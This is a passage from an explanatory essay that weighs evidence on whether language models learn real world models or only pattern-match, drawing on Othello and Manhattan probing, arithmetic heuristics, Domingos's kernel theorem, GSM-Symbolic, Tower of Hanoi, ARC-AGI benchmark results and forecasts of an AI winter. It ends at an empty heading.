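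Later work strengthened the result. The linear probes had done badly partly because they classified discs as black or white. *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (2023) classified them instead as belonging to the player about to move or to the opponent, and linear probes could then recover the board. Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, trained seven language models of different designs on Othello and concluded that all had learned the layout of the board.

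### Good directions from an impossible map

In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (2024), Vafa, Chen and colleagues doubted that legal moves and successful probes were enough evidence of a world model. They gave the example of a game in which players drop discs into seven columns, each with room for 1,000 discs. A program that picks a column at random uses no information about the board, but it makes a legal move in more than 99% of positions because columns are rarely full.

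A realistic test used the street network of Manhattan, which has 4,580 intersections and 9,846 streets. Each training route was the shortest path between the start and end points of a real taxi ride, written as a series of compass directions. A transformer trained on 2.9 million of these routes found the true shortest route for 97% of trips it had not seen, and a linear probe could read the driver's current intersection from the model's activity with 91% accuracy.

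The next test compared different routes to the same corner. If the destination is also the same, the model should accept the same directions from there, whichever route came before. It did so in only 10% of cases. The test is strict, because one sampled continuation that the model accepts after one route and rejects after the other counts as a failure. But when Vafa and colleagues reconstructed street maps from their models' directions, the maps contained streets running in impossible directions and flyovers across other streets. Correct directions with the same proportion of random mistakes added produced a map much closer to the real one, so random mistakes cannot explain the result.

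A driver would notice the fault at the first road closure. Vafa and colleagues imitated closures by sometimes replacing the model's next turn with a random legal one. They did the same with the moves of the two Othello models from Li and colleagues' study. The table shows how many routes and games remained valid to the end:

| Trained on | No detours | 1% of turns | 10% | 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
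| Shortest routes | 99% | 69% | 8% | 0% |
| Random routes | 99% | 99% | 100% | 97% |
| Championship Othello | 100% | 66% | 5% | 1% |
| Random Othello | 100% | 99% | 97% | 99% |

Routes in the shortest-route data average nearly 40 turns, so with a 1% chance of a detour at each turn, about a third of trips include a detour. About a third of trips also failed, which suggests that a single detour was usually enough to make the model fail.

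The models trained on random routes and random games hardly suffered. The Othello model trained on random games also treated the same position alike in 98% of cases, while the model trained on championship games almost never did. So Li and colleagues were right about their better model, and Vafa and colleagues were right that good play can hide the lack of a coherent representation of the board. The models differed in their training data. Shortest routes contain no examples of recovering from a wrong turn, and champions rarely make the foolish moves that would reveal the rest of the rules.

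The larger number of random routes may also have helped. But Vafa and colleagues trained another model on 31 million routes, each the shortest after street lengths had been slightly altered. This model had 1.5 billion parameters, as many as the random-route model and about 17 times as many as the shortest-route model, yet it handled detours no better than the smaller one. Variety in the training routes seems to have mattered more than size. This should worry people who expect language models to form accurate pictures of the world, since most human writing is closer to championship Othello than to random moves. Even the random-route model treated the same place alike in only half the cases.

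### Orbits without a law of gravity

Johannes Kepler described the shapes of the planets' orbits in the seventeenth century, and Isaac Newton later found the law of gravity that explains them. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) asked whether a network that can predict orbits, as Kepler could, has also found something like Newton's law. They trained a transformer with 109 million parameters on 10 million simulated solar systems, and it predicted planets' positions almost perfectly.

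They then fine-tuned the model to predict the force on each planet. Under Newton's law, this force is proportional to *m*₁*m*₂/*r*², the product of the two masses divided by the square of the distance between them. A model that already used this law to make predictions should need only a few examples. Given the true forces for 1% of the points in our solar system, the model predicted the rest badly. Vafa and colleagues repeated the experiment with thousands of solar systems and had a program search for the formula that best fitted the model's predictions. It found a different formula for each of five samples, including cos(cos(2.19*m*₁)), which doesn't depend on distance. The same search found Newton's law every time when they ran it on the predictions of a much simpler method that had the true masses, positions and velocities.

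The test is arguably unfair, because a planet's mass has almost no effect on its orbit around a much heavier sun and so cannot be inferred from positions alone. Vafa and colleagues partly allowed for this by giving the model two true forces from each system in the test, leaving only the distance to vary within a system. They also tried pairs of bodies with similar masses, and the model again produced a false law.

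A better objection is that fine-tuning measures what a model learns easily next, which may differ from what it already represents. In the same study, the Othello results depended on the task. Vafa and colleagues fine-tuned a transformer already trained on Othello to predict random labels for board positions, then checked whether it gave the same label to different move orders leading to the same board. It scored 0.70 out of 1, no better than a transformer with no Othello training. But when the task was to say which colour had more discs, Othello training raised accuracy from 75% to 96%. The models seem to have learned a good deal about the board while grouping together positions that allow the same next moves. When the researchers had some models reconstruct whole boards, the boards often contained mistakes but allowed exactly the same moves as the real ones.

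That is what their training rewarded. Orbits are a similar case, because a model trained only to predict the next position doesn't need to represent forces. *From Kepler to Newton* (2026) investigates why the orbit model failed and attributes what a transformer learns about a world partly to its inductive biases, the preferences its design and training give it among solutions that fit the data. Consistent with this, Pablo Lemos and colleagues in 2023 recovered the law of gravity from orbital data with a network that had Newton's laws of motion built into its design.

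Vafa and colleagues also gave a small version of the force problem to o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, three general-purpose reasoning models from 2025. Each model received a planet's positions and ten true force values, but was not told that the values were forces. Most of the predictions were poor. All three models could have stated Newton's law if asked, so they failed because they did not recognise that it applied. The test covered only five solar systems, and much stronger models have appeared since.

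### Arithmetic from partial rules

Full-sized language models learn arithmetic as a by-product of training on text. In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) examined how four of them, including two versions of Meta's Llama 3, answered prompts such as "226 − 68 =". The models had to answer without writing out any steps.

To find which parts of the model do arithmetic, researchers ran it on one sum and replaced the activity of a single part with that part's activity on a different sum. If the answer changed, they counted the part as involved. In the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3, about 200 units in each later layer, or 1.5% of the units in that layer, were enough for correct arithmetic. Most of these units responded to a simple numerical pattern. For example, one was active on subtractions with a result between 150 and 180, and it slightly raised the probability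 of every number in that range.

Many weak rules can together identify one number. Suppose one rule favours answers from 150 to 180, another favours answers that end in 8, and a third favours answers that leave a remainder of 2 when divided by 3. The first two leave 158, 168 and 178, and only 158, the right answer, also satisfies the third. Nikankin and colleagues matched 91% of the most important units to rules of this type. They called the result a "bag of heuristics" and concluded that the models neither memorise sums nor follow a proper algorithm.

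The circular method also combines partial rules. None of the five frequencies in Nanda and colleagues' network can separate the right answer from every wrong one without the others. But all five follow from one formula that holds for every pair of numbers, whereas a collection of separate rules may fail on some sums. In the sceptical argument's terms, these models go well beyond retrieval but lack a rule in Marcus's sense. The result describes models from 2024 or earlier that answered without writing out the steps. A current reasoning model can write them out, and a mistake in one partial rule then matters less if a later step corrects it.

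### Domingos's theorem

A mathematical result seems to settle the matter for the sceptics without any need to look inside a network. Domingos (2020), in *Every Model Learned by Gradient Descent Is Approximately a Kernel Machine*, proved that a model trained by following the slope of its error gives an output of the form

*y*(*x*) = *y*₀(*x*) + Σᵢ *a*ᵢ*K*(*x*, *x*ᵢ)

where *x* is the new input, *y*₀ is the output of the untrained model, and the sum runs over all the training examples *x*ᵢ. *K* measures how similar the new input is to each example, and *a*ᵢ is the weight of that example. The formula is exact if the training steps are infinitely small and approximate otherwise. A kernel machine is a method that stores its examples and answers by comparing new cases with them, so Domingos concluded that deep networks do much the same.

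The model *wx* + *b*, in which correcting one answer moved the others, also shows where the similarity comes from. It gave *x* for every input *x* until one update on the input 3 added 0.2 × (3*x* + 1). The new output is therefore *x* + 0.2 × (3*x* + 1), which has the form of Domingos's formula: the untrained model plus a weight times a similarity. To get 3*x* + 1, take the effect of each parameter on the output for *x*, which is *x* for *w* and 1 for *b*. Multiply these by the corresponding effects for the training input, 3 and 1, and add the products. Domingos's *K* adds up this similarity over the whole course of training:

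*K*(*x*, *x*ᵢ) = ∫ ∇*y*(*x*) · ∇*y*(*x*ᵢ) d*t*

where ∇*y* is the list of the parameters' effects.

In the model *wx* + *b*, the similarity between *x* and 3 stays 3*x* + 1 throughout training. In a network with several layers, the effect of one parameter depends on the values of the others, so training changes which inputs count as similar. A network that adds on a five-hour clock might come to treat two sums as similar exactly when they have the same answer. Then 3 + 4 would be similar to 1 + 1 but not to 3 + 3, even though 3 + 4 and 3 + 3 share a number. Such a network would answer by resemblance to its examples, but it would have to do the addition to find which examples resemble the question. A network can therefore weight its examples by similarity and still have learned the rule.

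An ordinary kernel machine gives each example a fixed weight, but Domingos acknowledges that the weights in his formula depend on the new input. A weighted sum of similarities can represent almost any function if its weights can change with each input, so the form of the equation rules out very little. The substantive claim is that the weights come from the errors the model made on its examples during training, as *On Interpolation Formulas Describing Neural Network Generalization* (2026) makes explicit.

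Domingos also thought his theorem cast doubt on the common view that deep networks discover new representations of their data, because the similarity comes from a function that engineers choose in advance. This conclusion is harder to defend, because engineers choose only the function's general form. Nobody put a circle into Nanda and colleagues' network or a board into the Othello model. The theorem also doesn't fully cover the modular-addition network, which was trained with a variant of gradient descent for which Domingos left the proof open. Weight decay, which that network needed to stop memorising, adds a term separate from the sum over examples.

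His argument is stronger when he uses the theorem to explain why networks can fail badly on inputs far from their training examples. If training has not made a new case similar to a familiar one, the sum provides little information about it. The Manhattan model trained on shortest routes had this trouble after a detour, but the one trained on random routes did not. The same formula applies to both, so only experiments can show which new inputs a particular network will treat as similar to its training examples.

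## Tests designed to expose pattern matching: altered sums, Tower of Hanoi and ARC

Nobody has analysed the inner workings of a commercial language model as thoroughly as Nanda and colleagues analysed those of their small network. Critics therefore mostly test these models with questions that a model relying on pattern matching should get wrong. Researchers have altered familiar school problems, lengthened a familiar puzzle and invented puzzles that no model could have seen. Models did badly on all of these at first. People still disagree about why, and about how much the later improvement proves.

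### School problems with new numbers

GSM8K is a collection of over 8,000 school mathematics problems that need only basic arithmetic. By 2024 many language models did well on it, but the questions and answers had been online since 2021, so some models may have seen them in training.

In *GSM-Symbolic*, Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024) turned 100 of the questions into templates. In an invented example, "Anna buys 4 bags of 6 apples and eats 5" becomes "*name* buys *x* bags of *y* *fruit* and eats *z*", with the answer *xy* − *z*. They filled in each template 50 times to make 50 tests of 100 questions each, then gave the tests to 25 models. Every version of a question needs the same steps, so a model that has learned the rule should do equally well on all of them.

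The scores varied from test to test. Gemma2-9B, a small open model from Google, scored over 12 points higher on its best test than on its worst, and Microsoft's Phi-3.5-mini scored about 15 points higher. Changing the numbers in the problems lowered scores more than changing the names.

Chance alone would produce much of this spread, as Desi Ivanova and colleagues argued in *Towards more rigorous evaluations of language models* (2025). Suppose a model has an 80% chance of getting any question right, whatever the names and numbers. Its score on 100 questions then has a standard deviation of √(100 × 0.8 × 0.2) = 4 points, and the best of 50 such tests typically beats the worst by about 18 points. Real questions differ in difficulty, which narrows the expected gap somewhat, but a gap of 12 or 15 points is still unremarkable. The spread does show that the models were unreliable, but an average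 of 80% already shows that.

For 21 of the 25 models, the score on the original questions was above the average for the altered ones. If each model independently had an even chance of doing better on either set, this would happen about once in 2,000 times. But the models' results were not independent, because they all answered the same 100 original questions, and slightly easier numbers in those would have helped nearly every model. Mirzadeh and colleagues suspected that answers had leaked into the training data. They kept the altered numbers close to the original ranges and checked that models could do the arithmetic, which makes a leak more plausible. For GPT-4o, the difference between the two sets was negligible.

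They also made questions longer. In one, a phone call costs $0.60 a minute for the first 10 minutes and $0.50 a minute after that, so a 60-minute call costs $31. If the rate drops again to $0.30 after 25 minutes, the answer is $24, and if bills over $10 also get a 25% discount, it is $18. Scores fell with each added clause, as schoolchildren's probably would.

The most damaging test added clauses that should not change the answer. In one question, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, "but five of them were a bit smaller than average". He has 44 + 58 + 88 = 190 kiwis, but OpenAI's o1-mini and Meta's Llama 3 subtracted the five small ones and answered 185. With clauses like this added, Phi-3-mini's accuracy fell by over 65%, and even o1-preview, an early reasoning model, did significantly worse. Showing a model eight solved versions of the same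 question, without the extra clause, usually didn't help.

A drop of that size can't be noise. The models seem to have learned the shortcut that "smaller" or "fewer" after a number usually means subtraction. School problems encourage this shortcut because they rarely contain unnecessary numbers. In a well-known French experiment from around 1980, primary-school pupils were told that a ship carried 26 sheep and 10 goats, and were asked for the captain's age. Most of them combined the two numbers. The kiwi result is therefore good evidence that models relied on a convention of school problems, but weaker evidence that they could not reason at all.

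These figures describe models from 2024 or earlier. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) credits GPT-5.6 Sol with solving the cycle double cover conjecture, a long-standing problem about networks of points and lines. A model that can do this probably subtracts the small kiwis less often than the 2024 models did. But solving hard problems doesn't show how easily irrelevant details mislead a model, and newer models have made a similar mistake in unfamiliar games.

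### How long a tower of disks takes to move

The Tower of Hanoi has three pegs and a stack of disks, with the largest at the bottom. The player must move the stack to the third peg, one disk at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one.

To move *n* disks, the player first moves the top *n* − 1 to the spare peg, then moves the largest disk, then moves the *n* − 1 on top of it. If *M*(*n*) is the number of moves, then *M*(*n*) = 2*M*(*n* − 1) + 1. One disk takes 1 move, two take 3, and in general *n* disks take 2ⁿ − 1. Ten disks take 1,023 moves and fifteen take 32,767, but the method stays the same. The puzzle therefore looks like a good way to test whether a solver has learned the rule or only memorised short solutions.

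In *The Illusion of Thinking*, Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025) tested reasoning models, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini, on the Tower of Hanoi and three other puzzles: swapping two rows of checkers, rearranging stacks of blocks, and ferrying pairs of people across a river under rules about who may be left with whom. Each model made 25 attempts at each puzzle size, and a simulator checked every move.

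Ordinary models matched or beat reasoning models on easy puzzles and used less text, but reasoning models did better on medium ones. Beyond a certain puzzle size, every model's accuracy fell to nearly zero. On the Tower of Hanoi, Claude 3.7 Sonnet was almost perfect with 5 disks but failed nearly every time with 8 or more.

Shojaee and colleagues had further reasons to think that the models lacked a general method. As puzzles neared the difficulty at which accuracy collapsed, the models wrote less reasoning, although they had plenty of tokens left. Giving them the correct algorithm in the prompt did not help. In Tower of Hanoi, Claude made more than 100 correct moves before its first mistake with 10 disks, but fewer than 50 with 12.

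### The replies about length and impossible puzzles

Lawsen (2025) replied within days in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, and credited the language model Claude Opus with most of the writing. Some of the river puzzles, those with six or more pairs and a boat for three, had no solution. Failing to solve them doesn't count against a model, so those results have to be excluded.

Lawsen's other objection was that models may have reached their token limit or stopped because the answer was getting long. A move takes about 10 tokens to write, and the limit for several models was 64,000. The table applies these figures to towers of different heights. The last two columns separately show the chance of writing the whole list without a mistake for a model that gets each move right 99% or 99.9% of the time.

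| Disks | Moves | Tokens | No mistake at 99% | No mistake at 99.9% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 31 | 310 | 73% | 97% |
| 8 | 255 | 2,550 | 8% | 77% |
| 10 | 1,023 | 10,230 | 0.003% | 36% |
| 12 | 4,095 | 40,950 | 0% | 2% |
| 15 | 32,767 | 327,670 | 0% | 0% |

The token limit rules out 13 disks or more, but the models' accuracy collapsed at around 8, where the answer would use only a small part of that limit. Lawsen concedes this and suggests that the models stopped early. In one replication, a model wrote that it would stop "to avoid making this too long". Stopping early may explain some failures, but not wrong moves in the middle of a list.

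A small, constant chance of error at each move explains more. A model that gets each move right 99% of the time would seem to collapse between 5 and 8 disks, even if it worked the same way at every size. Lawsen objects that this explanation assumes a model can't notice and adapt to its own limits. The explanation also predicts that first mistakes should come at about the same move with 12 disks as with 10, but Claude's came earlier with 12. This evidence is suggestive at best, because there were only 25 attempts at each size.

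Lawsen also asked several models for a short program that prints the solution for 15 disks, and nearly all the programs were correct. He ran only a few trials. The program is in many textbooks, so a model could produce it from memory. The original test measured whether a model could carry out the method by itself for hundreds of steps, and the models of 2025 could not. Most people would also make a mistake somewhere in 1,023 moves, and a sensible person would write the program instead.

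Failures on the river puzzle are harder to explain by the length of the solution. Three pairs can cross in 11 trips, yet Claude usually went wrong by about the fourth, although it could make 100 correct moves in the Tower of Hanoi. Shojaee and colleagues suggest that solutions to larger river puzzles are rare on the web. Lawsen points out that the Tower of Hanoi requires no search, since the method dictates each move, while other puzzles require choosing among many options. Both explanations fit the results. Comparing performance on a river puzzle that has many published solutions with performance on an equally hard one that has none would help to distinguish them.

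Later in 2025, Iñaki Dellibarda Varela and colleagues repeated two of the experiments for their paper *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*. When they used only river puzzles that have solutions, models solved puzzles with more than 100 pairs. On the Tower of Hanoi, models still had trouble at around 8 disks, even when they could give the moves in stages, so the output limit did not fully explain their difficulty.

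*Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, by Elliot Meyerson and colleagues, describes a system that in the same year solved the tower with 20 disks, which takes 1,048,575 moves, without error. The system asks a model for each move several times and accepts an answer only when it leads the vote by a large enough margin. This shows that a model's small errors need not add up. But people divided the task into steps that the model could manage, and in most jobs working out the steps is a large part of the work.

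### Chollet's definition and a puzzle with coloured shapes

In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), François Chollet, then at Google, argued that tests of skill say little about intelligence, because developers can buy skill with practice data or build it in by hand. He defined intelligence as efficiency in acquiring skills across a range of tasks. In outline, his formula averages

generalisation difficulty / (priors + experience)

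over the tasks. "Priors" are what a system knows before it starts, and "generalisation difficulty" is how far the task goes beyond what it has met. Two players who reach the same level at a new game are not equally intelligent by this measure if one practised ten times and the other ten thousand.

Chollet's test, the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC, now called ARC-AGI-1), consists of puzzles with coloured grids. Cognizant's *Small AI Model Reaches 76% on ARC-AGI 1* (2026) describes the format. A grid has at most 30 by 30 cells in ten colours. Two to six pairs of grids show a "before" and an "after", and the solver has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. An invented puzzle might go like this:

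- **First pair:** a red square of four cells is at the top left and a single blue cell at the bottom right. Afterwards only the red square is left.
- **Second pair:** a red bar of two cells is at the top left, a green bar of three cells is in the middle, and a single blue cell is at the bottom. Afterwards only the green bar is left.
- **New grid:** it contains a yellow square of four cells, a blue L-shape of five cells and a red bar of three cells.

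After the first pair, the rule could be "keep red", "keep the top left shape", "remove blue" or "keep the largest shape". The second pair rules out all but the last, so the answer is the blue L-shape alone. A solver that relied on colour would get this wrong. The puzzle requires some basic ideas, such as what counts as one object and which object is bigger, but hardly any knowledge of the world. Every puzzle has its own rule, so memorising answers to old ones doesn't help.

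### The first two versions fall

Language models did very badly on the ARC puzzles for years. GPT-3 scored 0% in 2020 and GPT-4o about 5% in 2024. In December 2024 OpenAI's o3 scored 75.7%, at a cost first estimated at about $20 a puzzle, and 87.5% with 172 times as much computation.

In March 2025 the ARC Prize Foundation, which Chollet had co-founded, released ARC-AGI-2, a harder version with rules that combine or depend on context. By May 2025 the best language models had scored 3.0%. According to ARC Prize, the winner of that year's public competition scored 24%, at a cost of $0.20 a puzzle. Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think scored 84.6% in February 2026. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* reports that Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 scored 90.4% in July, and 97.5% on the original puzzles.

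Several techniques contributed to this. Reinforcement learning taught models to write out long chains of reasoning, and o3 also produced many attempts at each puzzle. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) describes a related technique, the "refinement loop", in which a system proposes a solution, gets feedback and revises it. In the shapes puzzle, a system might write a program for "keep red", run it on both pairs, find that it fails on the second and try another rule. This works because each puzzle comes with solved examples, so the system can check a rule before using it. Siegel thought machines would lack this kind of checking outside narrow tasks.

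Other systems train during the test. Rotating and reflecting both grids of a pair gives eight versions of it, and swapping colours gives many more, so a few examples can become a small training set. Vakde's *44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents* describes training a small network from scratch for an hour and a half. The network learned from the training puzzles and from the solved examples in the test puzzles, but not from the hidden answers. Cognizant's network of 75 million parameters solved about 76% of a public set of ARC-AGI-1 puzzles after roughly four hours on one chip, but only 17% on ARC-AGI-2.

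These small networks complicate the arguments of both the sceptics and their critics. They were not trained on internet text, so they could not have retrieved the answers from it, and they learned to apply new rules from a few examples. But they can't do anything except solve ARC puzzles, so a high score on ARC-AGI-1 doesn't require general intelligence, even if its designers hoped it would.

### Games without instructions

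ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, replaced the grids with small turn-based games. The player gets no instructions and has to experiment to learn what the controls do and what counts as winning. The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* reports that people with no preparation solved all 135 games and that every language model tested scored below 1%.

A model's score depends on how many actions it needs. For each level, the formula is

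(human actions / model's actions)²

with a maximum of 1. If a person needs 10 actions and the model needs 20, the model scores 25%, and if it needs 100, it scores 1%. A score below 1% therefore doesn't mean that a model failed at 99% of what it tried. The squaring makes it hard to do well by pressing buttons at random until something works.

In May 2026 the models' mistakes still looked like pattern matching. The Decoder's *Even the latest AI models make three systematic reasoning errors* summarises the foundation's analysis of 160 games by GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. The models repeatedly mistook new games for Tetris, Pong or other familiar games. GPT-5.5 suggested that a game about combinations of keys might be Breakout, and used up its moves on that theory. In another game, Opus 4.7 identified within six steps that one action turned a container and another poured paint, but never inferred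 that it had to line up the container before pouring.

Four months later GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on the standard test. The table also shows results with software that the model's own developer provides for managing its memory:

| Model | Standard test | With the developer's memory settings |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.25% | |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.43% | |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 1.5% | |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | 38.3% |
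| Claude Opus 5 | 30.2% | |
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | |

The 38.3% comes from OpenAI's own run. The scores for the last three models come from *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026), an article on the news site Paktechstan about the results the foundation announced in December. When GPT-5.6 Sol reached 7.8%, the newsletter writer Alberto remarked in *OpenAI GPT-5.6* that models would exhaust the test by the end of the year if the trend continued. They did so in September with the developers' settings, but have not yet done so on the standard test.

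ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* describes the notes Astra wrote as it played. The model invented a shorthand for each game. In one, "extend8 to3; retract10 to2" was part of a plan for moving two mechanisms in order. Astra recorded objects, positions and rules, and used these notes to work out moves in advance. This is close to the symbol manipulation that earlier critics thought neural networks lacked, although nobody programmed the notation. In a separate test that let it run code, Astra wrote a maze solver for one game, then added modules for combat and for predicting the guards' patrols.

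### Two ways to run the same model

A harness is the software around a model in a test, which supplies its tools, memory and task format. In the standard harness, Astra could carry only the notes it wrote from one request to the next. The other harness also kept its hidden reasoning and used compaction, which summarises a long history instead of cutting it off. Astra scored 96.7% in this second harness with its reasoning effort set to "none", compared with 62.7% in the standard harness at maximum effort.

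OpenAI complained in July that the standard test discarded GPT-5.6 Sol's reasoning after every action. It seems reasonable to let a model keep its reasoning, since a person playing a game can remember what they were thinking one move ago. In The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, Chollet accepts general settings that every customer can use, as long as testers report them and the cost, but rejects harnesses that contain knowledge about the test. The reason is clear from an experiment with Duke University. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 97.1% on a known game with a hand-designed harness but 0% on an unfamiliar game, because the harness's designers had done the generalising for the known game.

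OpenAI's memory features do not contain solutions to any game, so the 99.9% is a real achievement of the system that customers can buy. The standard test is still better for comparing companies. Many reports compared Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, as TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* says its own coverage did. On the same harness, the score rose from 7.8% to 62.7%, which is still a large increase.

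Astra scored 62.7% in a run that cost $26,098 and 99.9% in one that cost $18,817, while GPT-5.5 had spent about $10,000 to score 0.43%. The ARC Prize Foundation paid its human players roughly $13 for each game they attempted, before bonuses. With the memory features and maximum effort, Astra needed fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels. The foundation says it had expected models to keep needing more actions than people even after they could solve the games.

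### Whether sceptics move the goalposts

ARC Prize still does not call Astra generally intelligent. It defines artificial general intelligence as the ability to learn any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. Unlike most real-world work, the games have fixed rules and definite goals, and they always respond to the same action in the same way. The foundation is now developing ARC-AGI-4, planned for early 2027, which Faisal says will test whether systems can come up with new ideas.

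Many supporters of AI find this move familiar and call it the "AI effect". People treat an ability as a sign of intelligence until a machine has it, and then decide it was only computation. Chess is the usual example. Before computers could play it well, McCarthy thought masterly play would require a grasp of chess ideas. After IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion in 1997, many people dismissed its play as brute search.

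The complaint is unfair to the foundation in one respect, because Chollet published his definition in 2019 and the foundation said when it launched ARC-AGI-3 that a perfect score would not prove general intelligence. Once everyone passes a test, researchers also need a new one to measure any remaining gap. Some of the dismissals were right, since Deep Blue could do very little except play chess.

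The complaint is much stronger against anyone who used ARC scores to show that trained models had reached a ceiling. Systems took about five years to do well on the first version, about eleven months on the second and about six months on the third, if results obtained with the developer's memory settings count. Test designers can probably always find something that current models do badly, but given this record, failure on a new test is weak evidence that models will still fail it in two years. A sceptic whose prediction has failed can reasonably make another, but should say in advance what result would count against it.

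### Whether developers train for the tests

Sceptics argue that rising scores can overstate a model's ability, because developers know which tests attract attention and can train on thousands of similar tasks without ever seeing the hidden questions. *ARC Prize 2025* concluded that how well that year's models could reason about a subject was limited by how well their training covered it, and that this had created new kinds of contamination. It noted that Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think used the correct ARC colours in its reasoning, although the prompt contained only numbers and did not mention ARC.

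In a more recent case, Anthropic developed Claude Opus 5 after the format of ARC-AGI-3 was public, and the model scored nearly four times the previous record on that test. It improved far less over its predecessor on Witness, a private set of puzzle games by Guanghan Ning. In one Witness game with common mechanics, it stated the hidden rules before making a move, but it did worse than Opus 4.8 on a game that combined rules in an unusual way. Ning thinks these results fit training on data from the same genre. The Decoder points out that neither result shows what Anthropic trained the model on.

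There is reason to doubt that training for the test explains everything, because preparing for a type of puzzle can't give a system the rule for a new puzzle. The scored games differ from the public ones, and success on the public games doesn't guarantee success on the scored ones. ARC Prize reports that one prize-winner in the 2026 competition said the public games were a poor guide to the official ranking. In that competition, four teams scored over 85% on a private set of ARC-AGI-2 puzzles with systems that can run offline. The best system, by Yi-Chia Chen, reached 91.25%.

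Practice matters under Chollet's definition of intelligence, because experience is in the denominator. If a developer has trained a model on a million invented games, its skill at a new game indicates less intelligence than the same skill in someone who has played fifty. ARC-AGI-3 counts the actions a model takes during the test but cannot count its earlier practice. Outsiders can't correct for this, because the companies don't publish enough about their training data.

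The accusation is therefore partly right, which means customers should expect a model to do better on work that resembles what its developer trained it for than on other work. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on real tasks from the research organisation Epoch AI. None met the standard Epoch expects of an employee, including the two that lead its general index of AI capabilities.

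### Learning on the job

One possible reason for that gap is that a model doesn't learn from its work as an employee does. Its parameters stay fixed after training, so although it can use whatever is in the current conversation, the next one starts from the same parameters. In 2025 the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel compared this to teaching the saxophone by sending each student away after one failed try and giving the next student written notes about what went wrong, which wouldn't teach anyone to play, however good the notes were.

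Developers could keep training a model while it is in use, but each update might change its answers on other subjects, as corrections do. Networks that train on new material tend to lose some of what they knew. A company that serves millions of people with one model would also have to keep each customer's information from reaching the others.

ARC-AGI-3 partly answers the sceptics by showing that models can learn while they work. Astra learned the rules of unfamiliar games over hundreds of moves without any change to its parameters, and better memory software was enough to raise its score from 62.7% to 99.9%. But a person can solve these games in minutes, so they don't test whether notes and summaries are enough for a job that lasts a year, where much of what people learn is hard to write down. That question is still open.

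### Learning from few examples, and LeCun's objection

The other common objection is that networks need far too much data. A child hears perhaps 100 million words by age thirteen. DeepMind's Chinchilla learned from about a trillion, roughly 10,000 times as many, and later models have used much more. Vakde considers this the most important problem in AI, and uses ARC to study it because ARC has only about 1,000 puzzles.

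Defenders reply that a model needs this training only once, and can then learn a new word from one definition or an ARC rule from two or three example pairs. This reply is convincing for subjects that people have written about at length, but less so for a rare disease or a new kind of machine, where the data don't exist.

Yann LeCun, who shared the Turing Award with Hinton and left Meta in 2025 to start his own company, thinks models have been learning from the wrong kind of data. By his estimate, a four-year-old has been awake for 16,000 hours and takes in about 2 million bytes a second through the eyes, or roughly 10¹⁴ bytes in total. That is about as much data as all the text used to train a large language model, and it comes from a richer source. LeCun wants machines that learn from video and other sensory data to predict the consequences of actions, without predicting every pixel. He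 does not expect language models to reach human-level intelligence, however large they become.

LeCun's byte count is a weak argument by itself, because children born blind also learn to speak and reason. The results on ARC-AGI-3 are more direct evidence against his view. He has long argued that language models cannot build a model of an unfamiliar environment and plan in it, but Astra did both in games it had to explore for itself. He can answer that a small game with fixed rules is nothing like a kitchen, where a robot has to cope with things that slip, spill and break. That claim can be tested, since companies are already trying to control robots with models developed from language models.

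## Forecasts of a third winter, from 2018 to the 2026 sell-off

Since 2018 sceptics have repeatedly forecast another AI winter. They usually count it as the third, after the disputed one of the 1970s and the collapse of expert systems. As evidence, they cite products that companies promised but failed to deliver, especially driverless cars, and the way earlier booms ended. In autumn 2026 AI shares fell sharply, and investors began to doubt that the industry's spending would pay off.

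### What the forecasters said

In May 2018 the computer vision researcher Piekniewski (2018) published the blog post *AI winter is well on its way*, which drew nearly a quarter of a million views. He compared an AI winter to a stock market crash, which is almost certain to come, though it is impossible to predict when. He expected the next winter "perhaps sooner rather than later".

Some of Piekniewski's evidence was flimsy. He counted the tweets of Andrew Ng, a prominent machine-learning researcher, which fell from 0.8 a day in 2016 to 0.26 in early 2018. His technical argument, which appears in full in VentureBeat's *The AI winter is well on its way* (2018), was more serious. Progress in image recognition had levelled off by the time networks used about 100 times as much computation as AlexNet, the network that started the boom in 2012. He concluded that more computation would achieve little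 without at least ten times as much data, and that in practice only simulated games could supply that much.

In *Artificial General Intelligence Is Not as Imminent as You Might Think* (Scientific American, 2022), Marcus predicted that investment would dry up if AI remained unreliable and continued to fail in unusual situations. He wrote that companies had publicised driverless cars, automated radiologists and all-purpose digital agents but had never delivered them. He gave no date for the winter, but thought human-level AI was probably decades away.

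The doubts of August 2025 were about the pace of progress. OpenAI had just released GPT-5, which many users liked less than its predecessor. Landymore reports in *Experts Concerned That AI Progress Could Be Speeding Toward a Sudden Wall* that the model improved only marginally on benchmarks. The release revived talk that progress would hit a "wall" and that an investment bubble would then burst. Google's Gemini 3 restored some confidence in November.

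### How the forecasts have done

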